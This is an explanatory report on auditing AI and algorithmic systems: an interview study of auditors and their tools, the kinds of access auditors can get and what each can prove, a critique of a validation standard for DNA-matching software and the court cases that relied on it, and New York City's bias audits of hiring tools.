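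Shen and colleagues propose research into technical methods that would reveal less of the training data. A developer could answer yes-or-no queries about particular works, although someone would still need the real data to check the answers. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove that every training step used only matching data. Or it could train the model inside sealed hardware that releases the data only to approved code. These methods could show which data a developer used, but an auditor would still have to trace the licences and consent behind it. They also need more work before they suit large models, and changing a single word in the dataset changes its fingerprint completely.

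Without the developer's help, data owners can plant a unique phrase or a hidden statistical pattern in their work before publishing it, then test whether a finished model has picked it up. This could give an auditor evidence even at deployment, but it can't help with work that developers collected before anyone marked it, and a developer may be able to remove the marks.

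## Evidence and tools: interviews with 35 auditors

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who carry out AI audits or build tools for them. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, government agencies, non-profits and newsrooms. The researchers also catalogued 390 audit tools, which they define as any software, service, checklist or framework that people use to conduct an audit.

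The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, and held 22 of the 27 interviews in North America and five in Europe. They searched for tools in English and stopped in September 2023, so the catalogue is mostly Western, lacks newer tools, and largely omits those that companies build for themselves and never advertise.

### Seven steps, from finding harms to getting them fixed

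Ojewale and colleagues sorted the tools into seven steps of an audit. They grouped interviewees' answers under the same steps afterwards, though they hadn't asked about the steps directly.

| Step | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms | 43 | A public database of incidents in which AI harmed people |
| Choosing standards | 184 | A fairness checklist for developers |
| Gaining transparency | 12 | A company's own interface for trying out its model |
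| Collecting data | 42 | Software that imitates visitors to a website |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Software that compares error rates between groups |
| Communicating results | 2 | Software that turns a dataset into charts |
| Advocacy | 13 | An online hub for people fighting automated cuts to benefits |

The numbers add up to 412, so some tools evidently serve more than one step.

Auditors from outside a company may not know which AI systems are in use. Incident databases help, but they mostly record harm after it has happened and often rely on second-hand reports. Interviewees wanted to hear from affected people, who notice problems that others don't anticipate, but Ojewale and colleagues found few tools for identifying these people and working with them. Auditors also worried about exploiting communities or consulting them only for show. Several proposed a law requiring companies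 to disclose their AI systems, the expected users and the results of past audits.

Standards are plentiful, but many are hard to apply. For example, the principle "treat applicants fairly" doesn't specify whether the auditor of a CV-ranking tool should compare selection rates or error rates, or how large a gap is acceptable. Of the 184 tools for this step, 75 are statements of principle and 41 are checklists or other self-assessments. Only six help auditors develop standards together with the people a system affects. Some interviewees found the material too vague, while others said it focused on fairness and neglected matters such as privacy. One worried that lawmakers were writing audits into policy before anyone had settled "What are we auditing for?" An interviewee at a large technology company wanted regulators to set a legal minimum, describe precise and feasible ways to meet it, and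 add best practices for companies that want to go further.

Auditors need evidence, and the easiest source is often the company they are auditing. For-profit companies built nine of the 12 transparency tools. These tools give outsiders access on terms that the company sets and can change. Interviewees complained that Reddit and Twitter had started charging for data that researchers relied on. Companies often ask auditors to explain their purpose in advance, which gives the companies a chance to prepare. One civil society auditor said that auditors who get access are usually "willing to say nice things" about the technology. A journalist wanted the law to require an "inspectability API", a standard interface through which researchers could test a platform using different user profiles and locations.

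Auditors can instead collect data without the company's help. They set up fake accounts, ask users to donate records of what a platform showed them, or write programs that copy information from websites. Most of these tools are free to use and adapt, but they take a lot of upkeep. The same journalist said the copying programs "break all the time". A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, whether they could be combined, and what to measure. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed for that job.

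Independent collection also carries legal risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a data donation tool. It first suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked after the commission called the statement inaccurate. Interviewees also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, if they broke a platform's terms of service. Even so, some journalists preferred to work from outside. One called inside access a potential "trap" because it shows only a small part of the system, whereas the outputs affect people's lives.

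Once auditors have data, they can choose from many performance tools, but they don't always trust them. One interviewee pointed out that varying a test's inputs can produce unrealistic users, such as a 25-year-old applicant with 20 years of experience. About 30% of performance tools are proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools in the catalogue, so outsiders can't always check how they work. Most of the tools measure accuracy, fairness or how a model reaches its results. Only two are specifically for qualitative analysis, and few test whether a system does its basic job, protects privacy or gives people a way to challenge a decision.

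The researchers found only two tools for communicating audit results, both for visualising datasets. They found no registry of audit reports that a journalist or regulator could search. One interviewee described an auditee blocking publication, and another described undue limits on an audit's scope.

The advocacy tools include a legal database and an app that helps gig workers avoid bad job offers. Interviewees said less about this step, and for most, such tools were still an aspiration. They were more concerned about the lack of consequences for auditees and the lack of funding. One argued that designing the penalties should be as important as designing the audit.

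### Plenty of measurement, little help with action

Of the 412 entries, 300 cover choosing standards and analysing performance, while 58 cover finding harms, communicating results and advocacy. Auditors can therefore find plenty of help answering a question already chosen, such as whether a CV-ranking tool selects men and women at similar rates, but much less help learning from applicants that the tool penalises career breaks or getting the employer to change it. This fits the finding by Birhane and colleagues that audits seldom lead to such changes.

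The imbalance can also encourage audit washing. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of technology that supposedly predicts criminality, which could get a respectable score from an accuracy tool without anyone asking whether it should exist. Very large companies built many of the most popular performance tools, so they influence what auditors measure even though auditors may need to examine them.

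The tool counts are only a rough guide to what auditors lack. A short list of principles counts as one tool, and so does a software package that took years to build. The count of two communication tools excludes ordinary programs for writing and publishing reports, so auditors are better equipped for that step than the count suggests. But the researchers searched hardest in the categories where they had found the fewest tools, so the shortage is unlikely to be due to insufficient searching.

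More tools would solve only some of these problems. Better reporting software won't stop an auditee who has the power to block a report. Many interviewees also build their own tools even when others exist, partly because existing ones don't fit the system they are examining. An in-house auditor also said that because the team had built the company's testing system, nobody could go elsewhere for a more convenient answer. But homemade tools are harder for others to check and have to be maintained. One interviewee suggested giving tools expiry dates.

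### What each kind of access can prove

Even a good tool is of little use if the auditor can't get the right evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares several kinds of access to an AI system and the claims each can support.

| What the auditor can examine | What it can help show | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | That a group is missing or under-represented | How the finished model treats that group |
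| Training procedure | That developers rewarded the model for the wrong thing | How much this changed its behaviour |
| The model's structure, without the values it learned | Which information goes in and how the parts connect | What the model does with that information |
| Answers to the auditor's own queries | How the model responds to the cases tested | Why it responds that way, or what its developers intended |
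| The complete trained model, including its learned values | How it responds, with clues to the cause of a fault | Why developers made their choices |

Developers can train very different models on the same data, because the result also depends on the training method and many smaller choices. An auditor who finds few women's CVs in a hiring tool's training data has good reason to investigate, but hasn't shown that the tool ranks women unfairly. Balanced data wouldn't prove that the tool is fair, either.

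Examining the training procedure can still reveal a bad decision early. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when it ranked posts. Its own data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit might have made the company justify or drop the weighting. But to measure the effect on users, an auditor would also have needed to see which posts the finished system showed them.

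They argue that auditors should at least be able to query the finished model, which they compare to crash-testing a car. Full access would also let auditors inspect every component, but queries reveal fewer trade secrets. With queries, an auditor can run the same test on differently built models or try situations that haven't yet occurred. For the CV-ranking tool, the auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break and compare the scores.

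Cen and Alur say that such results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This claim is too strong, because a developer could give the auditor a different version from the one that employers use. They acknowledge this problem when they list ways of preventing manipulation as future work. They also accept that queries alone can't show whether developers followed good practice, and often don't show how to repair a fault. Casper and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, argue that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. Cen and Alur agree in some cases, but think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

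### Who has to prove what

The amount of evidence an auditor needs also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. Suppose the standard says that the tool's selection rates for men and women may differ by at most η, the permitted gap. The auditor can define:

g = |selection rate for men − selection rate for women| − η

The tool complies if g is zero or less. The auditor sees only a sample of applicants, so the true value of g is uncertain and the auditor has to start from a presumption.

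If an auditor presumes compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, an employer can benefit from sharing less data. Suppose the standard permits a gap of one percentage point between selection rates, and a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. If the true gap were within the limit, a difference this large would appear by chance only about 4% of the time, so by the usual 5% threshold the auditor can conclude that the tool breaks the standard. But suppose the employer hands over only a fifth of the records, in which the tool selected 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The selection rates are the same, but with so few records a difference this large would appear by chance roughly 40% of the time, and the auditor would continue to presume that the tool complies.

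If the auditor presumes that the tool does not comply, the employer has to supply enough evidence to show that it does. This gives the employer a reason to cooperate instead of withholding records, but it can be hard on small employers, who may have too few applicants to prove compliance. Cen and Alur do not recommend one presumption for every case, but they want whoever sets the rules to make the choice openly.

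Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent checks on a compliant tool, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

### When auditors test a part and report on the whole

Querying a model produces evidence about that model, but people usually encounter it as part of a larger system. Testing the model alone would miss problems in the surrounding software or in how people use the model's output. In the hiring example, the ranking model may work well while the software that reads CVs drops half the text from any CV with two columns. Recruiters may also treat a score as a final decision when the developer meant it as advice.

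Aviation has long had audits for this kind of failure. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, begin with the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes mainly to control software installed without adequate review and to pilots' lack of training to handle its errors.

To find out how AI auditors handle such risks, researchers screened 4,259 documents and analysed the 58 that examined how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system interacts with its surroundings or with other AI systems. Even among these 58, many treated measurements of a model as if they described the entire system. For example, one audit of AI systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, measured only the models' performance, so it could not show how a clinic's equipment or doctors' use of the results would affect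 patients.

Over half of the documents did not explicitly name an auditor role. About two thirds described several people sharing the work, often including the system's own developers. Sharing the work can bring in useful knowledge, as when a radiologist and a data scientist review a tool's mistakes together, but it can also leave nobody clearly responsible for the conclusion. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and nearly three quarters described an internal approach to auditing. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

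The review is better evidence about published methods than about what commercial auditors do, because roughly two thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The database searches ended in November 2024. The researchers selected documents for their attention to whole systems, yet the documents still relied on model tests, so AI audits in general may look beyond the model even less often.

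### A prototype for outside assessors

Kim and colleagues have tried to give outside assessors a method that covers the whole system and everyone involved in it. Their prototype has four parts:

1. A responsibility matrix sets out how far each group should be involved at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities.
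2. An interview protocol provides questions for each group, so that the assessor can check whether people did what the matrix expects of them.
3. A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor grades both the process and its outcome. For example, one row covers whether the team considered how the AI would fit into existing work, and another covers how well it actually fits.
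4. A report template combines the grades into an overall rating and adds recommendations. The lowest rating means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system, so an organisation that withholds evidence can't earn a good result.

The researchers tried the method on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. Four people who had worked on it said leaders had pushed the project through to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the intended users, and one designer said they ended up "building something that no one was asking for".

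The second, still in testing, was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three end-users. One end-user wanted to know how the model went on to affect people but had no way of finding out. She or he also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and staff struggled to answer questions about earlier decisions.

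These trials tested only part of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they couldn't check what interviewees told them about outcomes. They also didn't interview anyone from the affected communities. The document-tagging case was a weak test of the maturity matrix, because the researchers had used interviews from that case to design the matrix. The housing case was a fairer trial, although members of the team that created the method also applied it there.

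The researchers also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked for their views. Most found it comprehensive and expected experienced professionals to learn it easily. One thought it too general, and another said it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some warned that different assessors might reach different judgments. The researchers found all six experts through their professional networks or referrals, and none had used the method. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped fund the work.

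The trials support the modest claim that people who know the method well can use it to draw out problems that staff already recognise. Two assessors would have to grade the same system separately and reach similar results to show that the method is reliable. Researchers would have to follow organisations over time, and compare them with others that keep their existing practices, to show that it improves systems. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and propose such long-term comparisons.

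Persuading companies to take part may be harder than refining the method. One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because in-house teams often know the business and its systems better. Kim and colleagues suggest that, when money is short, an outside assessment may be most valuable at the planning stage. In the document-tagging project, an assessor could have asked then whether anyone wanted the tool, though leaders eager to show progress on AI might have gone ahead anyway.

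## Testing before use: a standard for DNA-matching software

Auditors looking for a standard often find only principles that are too vague to apply. US crime laboratories have one that looks much more exact, the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (ASB 018, 2020), published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' Standards Board. Its numbered clauses set out how a laboratory must test software that interprets mixed DNA samples. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five test reports from four laboratories and concluded that a laboratory could comply with the standard's wording and still miss most of its goals.

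### How the software weighs a mixed sample

If several people have handled a gun, a swab may pick up DNA from all of them. Analysts look at set locations in the DNA, where each person normally has two variants, one from each parent. The variants show up as peaks on a chart, so six peaks at one location suggest at least three people.

Counting people this way is unreliable. The equipment can produce false peaks, which lead analysts to count too many people. Analysts can also count too few, because variants may go undetected when there is little DNA, and two people who share a variant, as relatives often do, may produce a single peak. In *United States v. Ortiz*, a federal judge (Curiel, 2024) cites a study of 31 laboratories in which analysts got the number right for 98% of three-person samples but wrong for 64% of five-person samples and every six-person sample.

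Probabilistic genotyping software interprets mixtures that are too complex to untangle by eye. The analyst enters the DNA data and an estimate of the number of contributors. The software searches for combinations of genetic profiles that could explain the peaks, then calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same result if an unknown person contributed instead

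A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The ratio is not the probability that the suspect contributed. Suppose 10,000 people, including the suspect, were equally likely to have left DNA on a gun, and the software reports a ratio of 1,000. The odds that the suspect left DNA start at 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by 1,000 gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%.

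The laboratory usually chooses both hypotheses it compares. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues (2025), writing on behalf of defence lawyers in *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society*, say that the second hypothesis may not match what the defendant argues. If that hypothesis assumes that the unknown contributors are unrelated, a relative of a true contributor can get a high ratio without having left any DNA.

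The two leading DNA-matching programs are STRmix and TrueAllele. STRmix's makers said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

### Why each laboratory has to test it

Developers test their own software, but ASB 018 also requires each laboratory to carry out an "internal validation" before using the software in casework. Results depend on the laboratory's equipment, procedures and analysts, and on the samples it receives. The validation should establish an operating range, which is the kinds of sample the laboratory has shown the software can handle. For example, the range might include samples with up to four contributors if there is enough DNA.

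The standard lists four things to test:

- accuracy: whether the software's answer agrees with a calculation by hand or by another program
- sensitivity: whether it supports the presence of people who did contribute
- specificity: whether it supports the absence of people who did not
- precision: how much the answer varies when the analyst repeats the same run.

Jin and colleagues treat internal validation as a kind of audit. It is mostly a first-party audit, because the laboratory tests software that it wants to use. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader also approves the documents that show compliance. On a one-page *OSAC Registry Compliance Form*, one laboratory answered "Yes" when asked whether it could follow all of ASB 018.

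### Five reports, read generously

The researchers collected every validation report for this kind of software from a public repository run by an association of crime laboratory directors. There were only five, totalling more than 280 pages, and all covered STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner (2016 and 2021), and the others from Colorado (2018), Palm Beach County in Florida (2019) and the Maryland State Police (2024).

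The researchers turned the standard's requirements for internal validation into questions about each report. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading. For example, laboratories must choose sample types that suit the software's intended use, so the researchers asked only whether any part of the report claimed that the laboratory had done so.

All five reports could count as compliant on this basis, but only Maryland's laboratory claimed compliance with ASB 018. Three of the reports predate the standard, and New York's 2021 report doesn't mention it.

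This is evidence of what the standard allows when read as loosely as possible, and a real assessor might be stricter. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, a state laboratory in Austin recorded its own adoption as only partial from October 2023 to May 2025, because it had not yet met provisions on documentation and conformance.

The standard also can't have caused weaknesses in reports that predate it. These reports matter because the laboratories could have kept the same practices and later claimed compliance. Jin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories considered their older work compliant, since none uploaded an updated version after 2020, but this inference is weak because uploading is voluntary. ASB 018 only advises laboratories to review earlier validations. One commenter on a draft objected that this "doesn't go far enough", according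 to the AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018* (2018).

### What the laboratories left out

Jin and colleagues drew on the framework by Ojewale and colleagues to compare the standard's goals with the reports at five steps of an audit: setting the scope, choosing expectations, measuring performance, judging the results and communicating them.

Testing should include the analyst, whose estimate of the number of contributors to a sample affects the likelihood ratio. But the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number, which they knew only because they were testing samples of known composition. Analysts don't have that information in casework. New York's 2021 tests used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person samples. The laboratory noted that several false negatives, in which the software wrongly excluded a true contributor, occurred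 in mixtures where analysts had underestimated the number of contributors.

Tests that use the true number of contributors can't detect this kind of error. If an analyst enters four for a five-person sample, the software has to fit five people's DNA to four profiles, and someone who left only a little DNA may not fit. New York's error rate of 63% is close to the 64% in the 31-laboratory study, so the problem probably isn't limited to New York. The laboratory wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice certain odd results and rerun the software correctly, but it didn't test whether analysts do so.

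Underestimating the number of contributors to a DNA sample is more likely to hide a true contributor than to implicate an innocent person, but it can do both. Curiel describes tests at San Diego's police laboratory in which treating five-person samples as having fewer contributors produced several false matches, with likelihood ratios of up to 539.

The choice of test samples and testers also affects the scope of a validation. Colorado and Maryland deliberately tested mixtures of relatives' DNA. The other laboratories mentioned only "varying" amounts of shared DNA, which would be true of almost any set of mixtures. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, the company behind STRmix, submitted the summary and data files for the validation. If ESR's employees also estimated the number of contributors, the results reveal little about Colorado's own analysts.

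Laboratories should also decide in advance what performance is good enough, but their reports often contain no explicit limit. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Without such a limit, an outsider can't tell whether an error rate of 30% would have been a failure. No laboratory mentioned what error rates a prosecutor or defence lawyer might accept.

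The tests often used few samples or a narrow range of them. All the accuracy tests used samples containing one person's DNA, although the standard also lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable. Maryland tested precision on one four-person sample, whereas New York used eight samples with two to five contributors in 2021. For sensitivity and specificity, Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York tested 40. Neither explained why its number was sufficient. If a failure never occurred in 17 mixtures, its true rate could still be as high as about 16% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 7% with 40 mixtures.

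When errors appeared, laboratories tended to explain them away. New York's laboratory wrote in 2016 that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix", and in 2021 it called some errors "not unexpected". Colorado's laboratory advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations that had produced false negatives. None of the laboratories used the errors to rule out a type of sample. Some treated likelihood ratios in a middle range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This filters out weak false matches but not strong ones, which can arise when people share many DNA variants.

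The reports also make it hard for outsiders to check the conclusions. Laboratories often described their samples as "varying" in some respect without giving the range. New York's 2016 report includes scatterplots that show several false positives, but it doesn't give the exact likelihood ratios for people who hadn't contributed DNA to the samples.

### How the wording permits this

Several requirements depend on verbs that demand very little:

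| Requirement in ASB 018 | What was enough on the loosest reading |
|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Some part of the report deals with each |
| Evaluate "user input parameters" | One experiment changes something that the user enters |
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Some part of the report considers its effect on the system's behaviour |
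| Perform "sufficient studies" of variability | At least two samples, covering at least one source of variability |

The standard leaves another gap by covering sensitivity and specificity in one clause and what the user enters in another. A laboratory can measure errors using the true number of contributors, then enter a different number in a separate experiment and note whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. This meets both requirements without measuring how often analysts' real estimates of that number lead to a wrong answer.

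The standard leaves some important terms undefined and defines others too narrowly. Its definition of validation refers to "predetermined specifications", but no clause requires a laboratory to write any. It often mentions "limitations" without defining them or requiring the laboratory to list those it finds. Its definition of a "system" covers software and hardware but leaves out the analyst. Many requirements apply to "studies" without specifying who must carry them out, so the developer could do the work.

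An internal validation must not go beyond the conditions that the developmental validation covered. This rule is almost impossible to break because, according to Jin and colleagues, the definition of developmental validation is so broad that it could include the internal validation itself.

### A requirement that an outsider could check

Clause 4.1.5 requires studies to "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A stricter version might read:

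> Before testing, the laboratory shall record the highest number of contributors it intends to analyse, which likelihood ratios count as errors, and the highest rates of false positives and false negatives it will accept. Its own casework analysts shall estimate the number of contributors in each test sample without knowing the true number, and run the software with their estimates. The samples shall include mixtures with one more contributor than the stated maximum. The laboratory shall publish the result for each sample and the error rates for each estimated number of contributors. It shall not use the software in casework for any estimated number of contributors at which an error rate exceeds its limit.

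An outsider could check when the laboratory set its limits, who made the estimates, and whether the casework rules match the results. The laboratory would still choose its own limits and could choose lax ones, but a defence lawyer could then ask it to justify them.

The version groups results by the estimated number of contributors because the true number is unknown in casework. A rule that limits the software to four contributors therefore limits it to samples that appear to have four or fewer. New York's analysts estimated four or fewer contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, so such a rule could let many five-person samples through. Testing mixtures with just over the maximum number of contributors would show what happens to these samples.

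This would take more staff time than running the software with known numbers. The clause also does not specify how many samples to use, so the standard would need to require laboratories to justify their choice separately.

### What courts do with validation

Before a jury hears DNA evidence, a US judge may have to decide whether the method behind it is reliable. Federal courts use the *Daubert* test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. One of its factors is whether standards govern the method, so a claim that the software complies with ASB 018 can help prosecutors get the evidence admitted.

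This happened in *United States v. Anderson*, a Pennsylvania case about illegal possession of a gun. Cybergenetics, the maker of TrueAllele, ran the analysis itself and obtained a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for the defendant, Hunter Anderson. It also supplied a document claiming compliance with ASB 018 paragraph by paragraph. The defence disputed compliance with only one provision, on testing software settings with new data. The trial judge, Brann (2023), accepted the claim of compliance and counted it in favour of admitting the evidence. Pennsylvania's state police had not validated TrueAllele themselves, but Brann considered that immaterial because Cybergenetics had operated it.

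Compliance was one of five factors in the ruling. Brann also relied on measured error rates and on peer-reviewed studies, including one that Virginia's forensic department prepared independently of Cybergenetics. The appeal court agreed in March 2026. In *United States v. Anderson*, Bove (2026) called the method "reliable enough" and wrote that the defence could challenge any flaws by cross-examination at trial. Cross-examination works best when the defence can see how the software performed on similar samples, and vague validation reports make that difficult. There was no trial in this case because Anderson had pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal.

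In *Ortiz*, the laboratory's tested range led to the opposite result. San Diego's police laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors. Its analyst estimated that a swab from a gun contained DNA from five people, and STRmix produced a likelihood ratio of 542 million for the defendant, Francisco Ortiz. A defence expert testified that several locations in the DNA had 12 peaks, which pointed to at least six people. The analyst thought two of the peaks were false, but the sample was small, and repeated testing had used up some of it. Nobody had told the analyst that the car in which police found the gun had also carried a mother and daughter, whose shared variants could hide a contributor.

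Prosecutors argued that STRmix would be reliable even if the estimate was wrong, because such errors tend to favour the defendant. Curiel was not persuaded, because none of the studies had tested how a wrong estimate affects the results for a six-person mixture, and the laboratory refused to analyse samples it believed had six contributors. He excluded the evidence in June 2024.

The judge could use the five-person limit because it was specific. It came from what the laboratory had tested and what its computers could handle. If the laboratory had recorded only that STRmix was fit for its purpose, as some reports in Jin and colleagues' study do, the defence would have found it harder to show that the sample fell outside the range.

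Jin and colleagues cite *United States v. Johnston* (2025) as another case in which a court excluded evidence outside a laboratory's validated range, but the grounds were broader. According to the summary by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues in *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, the judge pointed to gaps in the laboratory's capability, facts the government had not given the laboratory, and the difficulty of analysing a comforter that six relatives had used. The judge also found the evidence irrelevant, because nobody disputed that the people whose DNA was on the comforter used it. The government appealed. In the same month, however, a New Jersey judge, Lemieux (2025), refused to exclude STRmix results from another case.

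### How far five reports can go

Because 91 US laboratories use STRmix, Jin and colleagues expected about 100 validation reports to exist. They found five, from laboratories that chose to publish. The laboratories drew on the same outside guidelines and a template from STRmix's developers, which may explain some of the repeated phrases. Laboratories that use TrueAllele may test and report differently.

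Two of the study's five authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses about this software. Krane was the defence expert in *Ortiz*, and Adams testified for the defence in *Anderson*. The study discloses that they do such work, and their experience helped the team understand technical reports. But that experience also gives them a professional interest in the subject, and Adams helped the lead author resolve confusion about the reports. Readers can check the quotations against the standard and the reports, which are public.

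The standard's goals are more open to dispute because the researchers had to infer some of them. They relied partly on the AAFS *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* to conclude that "limitations" means boundaries on use, but AAFS states there that its factsheets are not intended to interpret any part of a standard.

Their list of requirements also leaves out clause 4.3, under which a laboratory must base its interpretation protocols on internal validation. Some limits may appear in those protocols instead of in the validation report. San Diego's rule against six-person samples was in its technical manual. NYC OCME's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Standard Operating Instructions* (2026) restricts STRmix to evidence processed with a particular DNA kit and two types of analyser. The absence of limits from the five reports therefore doesn't prove that the laboratories had none. Even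 where a protocol states a limit, an outsider would still need to see how it followed from the test results.

Laboratories also have good reasons to want flexibility. The standard deliberately sets no minimum number of studies or samples, and its annex notes that methods and data will vary between laboratories. A small laboratory that never analyses more than three contributors shouldn't have to test five-person mixtures, and a fixed number could become outdated as software improves. Jin and colleagues accept that laboratories need room for judgment, but they want each laboratory to state its intended range and its definition of acceptable performance, so that others can hold the laboratory to both.

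### Writing a better standard

Jin and colleagues warn mainly against standards that fit existing practice too closely, which are easier to adopt but can make weak practice look official. The researchers recommend that standard-setters describe the outcome they want at each step of an audit, work out the least someone could do to comply, and change the wording if that minimum wouldn't achieve the outcome. Other researchers have found that the vague scope of New York City's hiring law causes similar problems.

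The study recommends specifying who must do the work, the minimum they must do, and which preliminary steps they must record. For instance, a laboratory can't show that its samples represent its casework until it has written down what that casework includes. SWGDAM's *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, a draft from a working group on DNA analysis, combines minimum requirements with best-practice guidelines.

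Jin and colleagues also want people other than laboratories and standards bodies to help write the rules. Defence lawyers may ask for fuller records, scientists for larger and more varied samples, and laboratories for tests they can afford. Bringing these groups together could reveal disagreements before a standard reaches court, though the study doesn't test whether this produces better audits. As an easy first check, standard-setters could apply a proposed clause to the five existing reports. If a report that relied on the true number of contributors still passed, the clause would need revising.

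## Deployment: New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is more exact than the DNA standard because it gives employers a formula for measuring bias in their hiring software. It is also looser, because it largely leaves employers to decide whether the law applies to them. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Because employers have to publish the results, the law has also produced a rare public collection of commercial AI audits.

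### What the law asks of employers

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that ranks CVs. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains the three duties of an employer or employment agency that uses one:

1. It must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit of the tool, and repeat the audit every year.
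2. It must publish a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website, or link to one.
3. It must tell applicants who live in the city, 10 business days before using the tool, that the tool will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it looks at.

Employers can meet the notice requirement by posting a general notice on their website, so some applicants may never see it. The duties apply to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office and to remote jobs attached to one. Agencies in the city must also comply.

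The audit has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women, but it doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. An earlier study of this law, also led by Groves, found that industry lobbying had helped to keep these characteristics out, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes.

Auditors can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The employer or vendor still hires them, so these are second-party audits. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. If a vendor arranges a shared audit for its customers, each employer is still responsible for making sure it took place.

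Much depends on whether a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count under the city's rules. The employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had pointed to. For a CV-ranking tool, that could work out as follows:

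| How the employer uses the tool | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| It automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Yes, because the score alone decides |
| The score counts for 40%, experience for 30% and the cover letter for 30% | Yes, because the score has the most weight |
| A recruiter recommends an applicant, and the employer turns her down because of her score | Yes, because the score overrules a person |
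| The score, experience and the cover letter count for a third each | No, because the score has no more weight than the others |
| The tool searches a CV database for people to invite to apply | No, because these people have not applied for a job |

The second and fourth employers may use the same software and treat applicants much the same way. If recruiters weigh applications in their heads, even the employer may not know which row it belongs in.

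### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that decides who advances, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = applicants in the group who advance ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

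Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". The tool in this example just passes at 0.8, but with one fewer successful woman the ratio would be 0.78. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and it is unstable in small samples. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, but rejecting one more woman lowers it to 0.6.

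Local Law 144 doesn't include the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.4 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, including the city's, under which its Commission on Human Rights handles complaints. The published ratio could therefore become evidence against the employer in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to avoid publishing.

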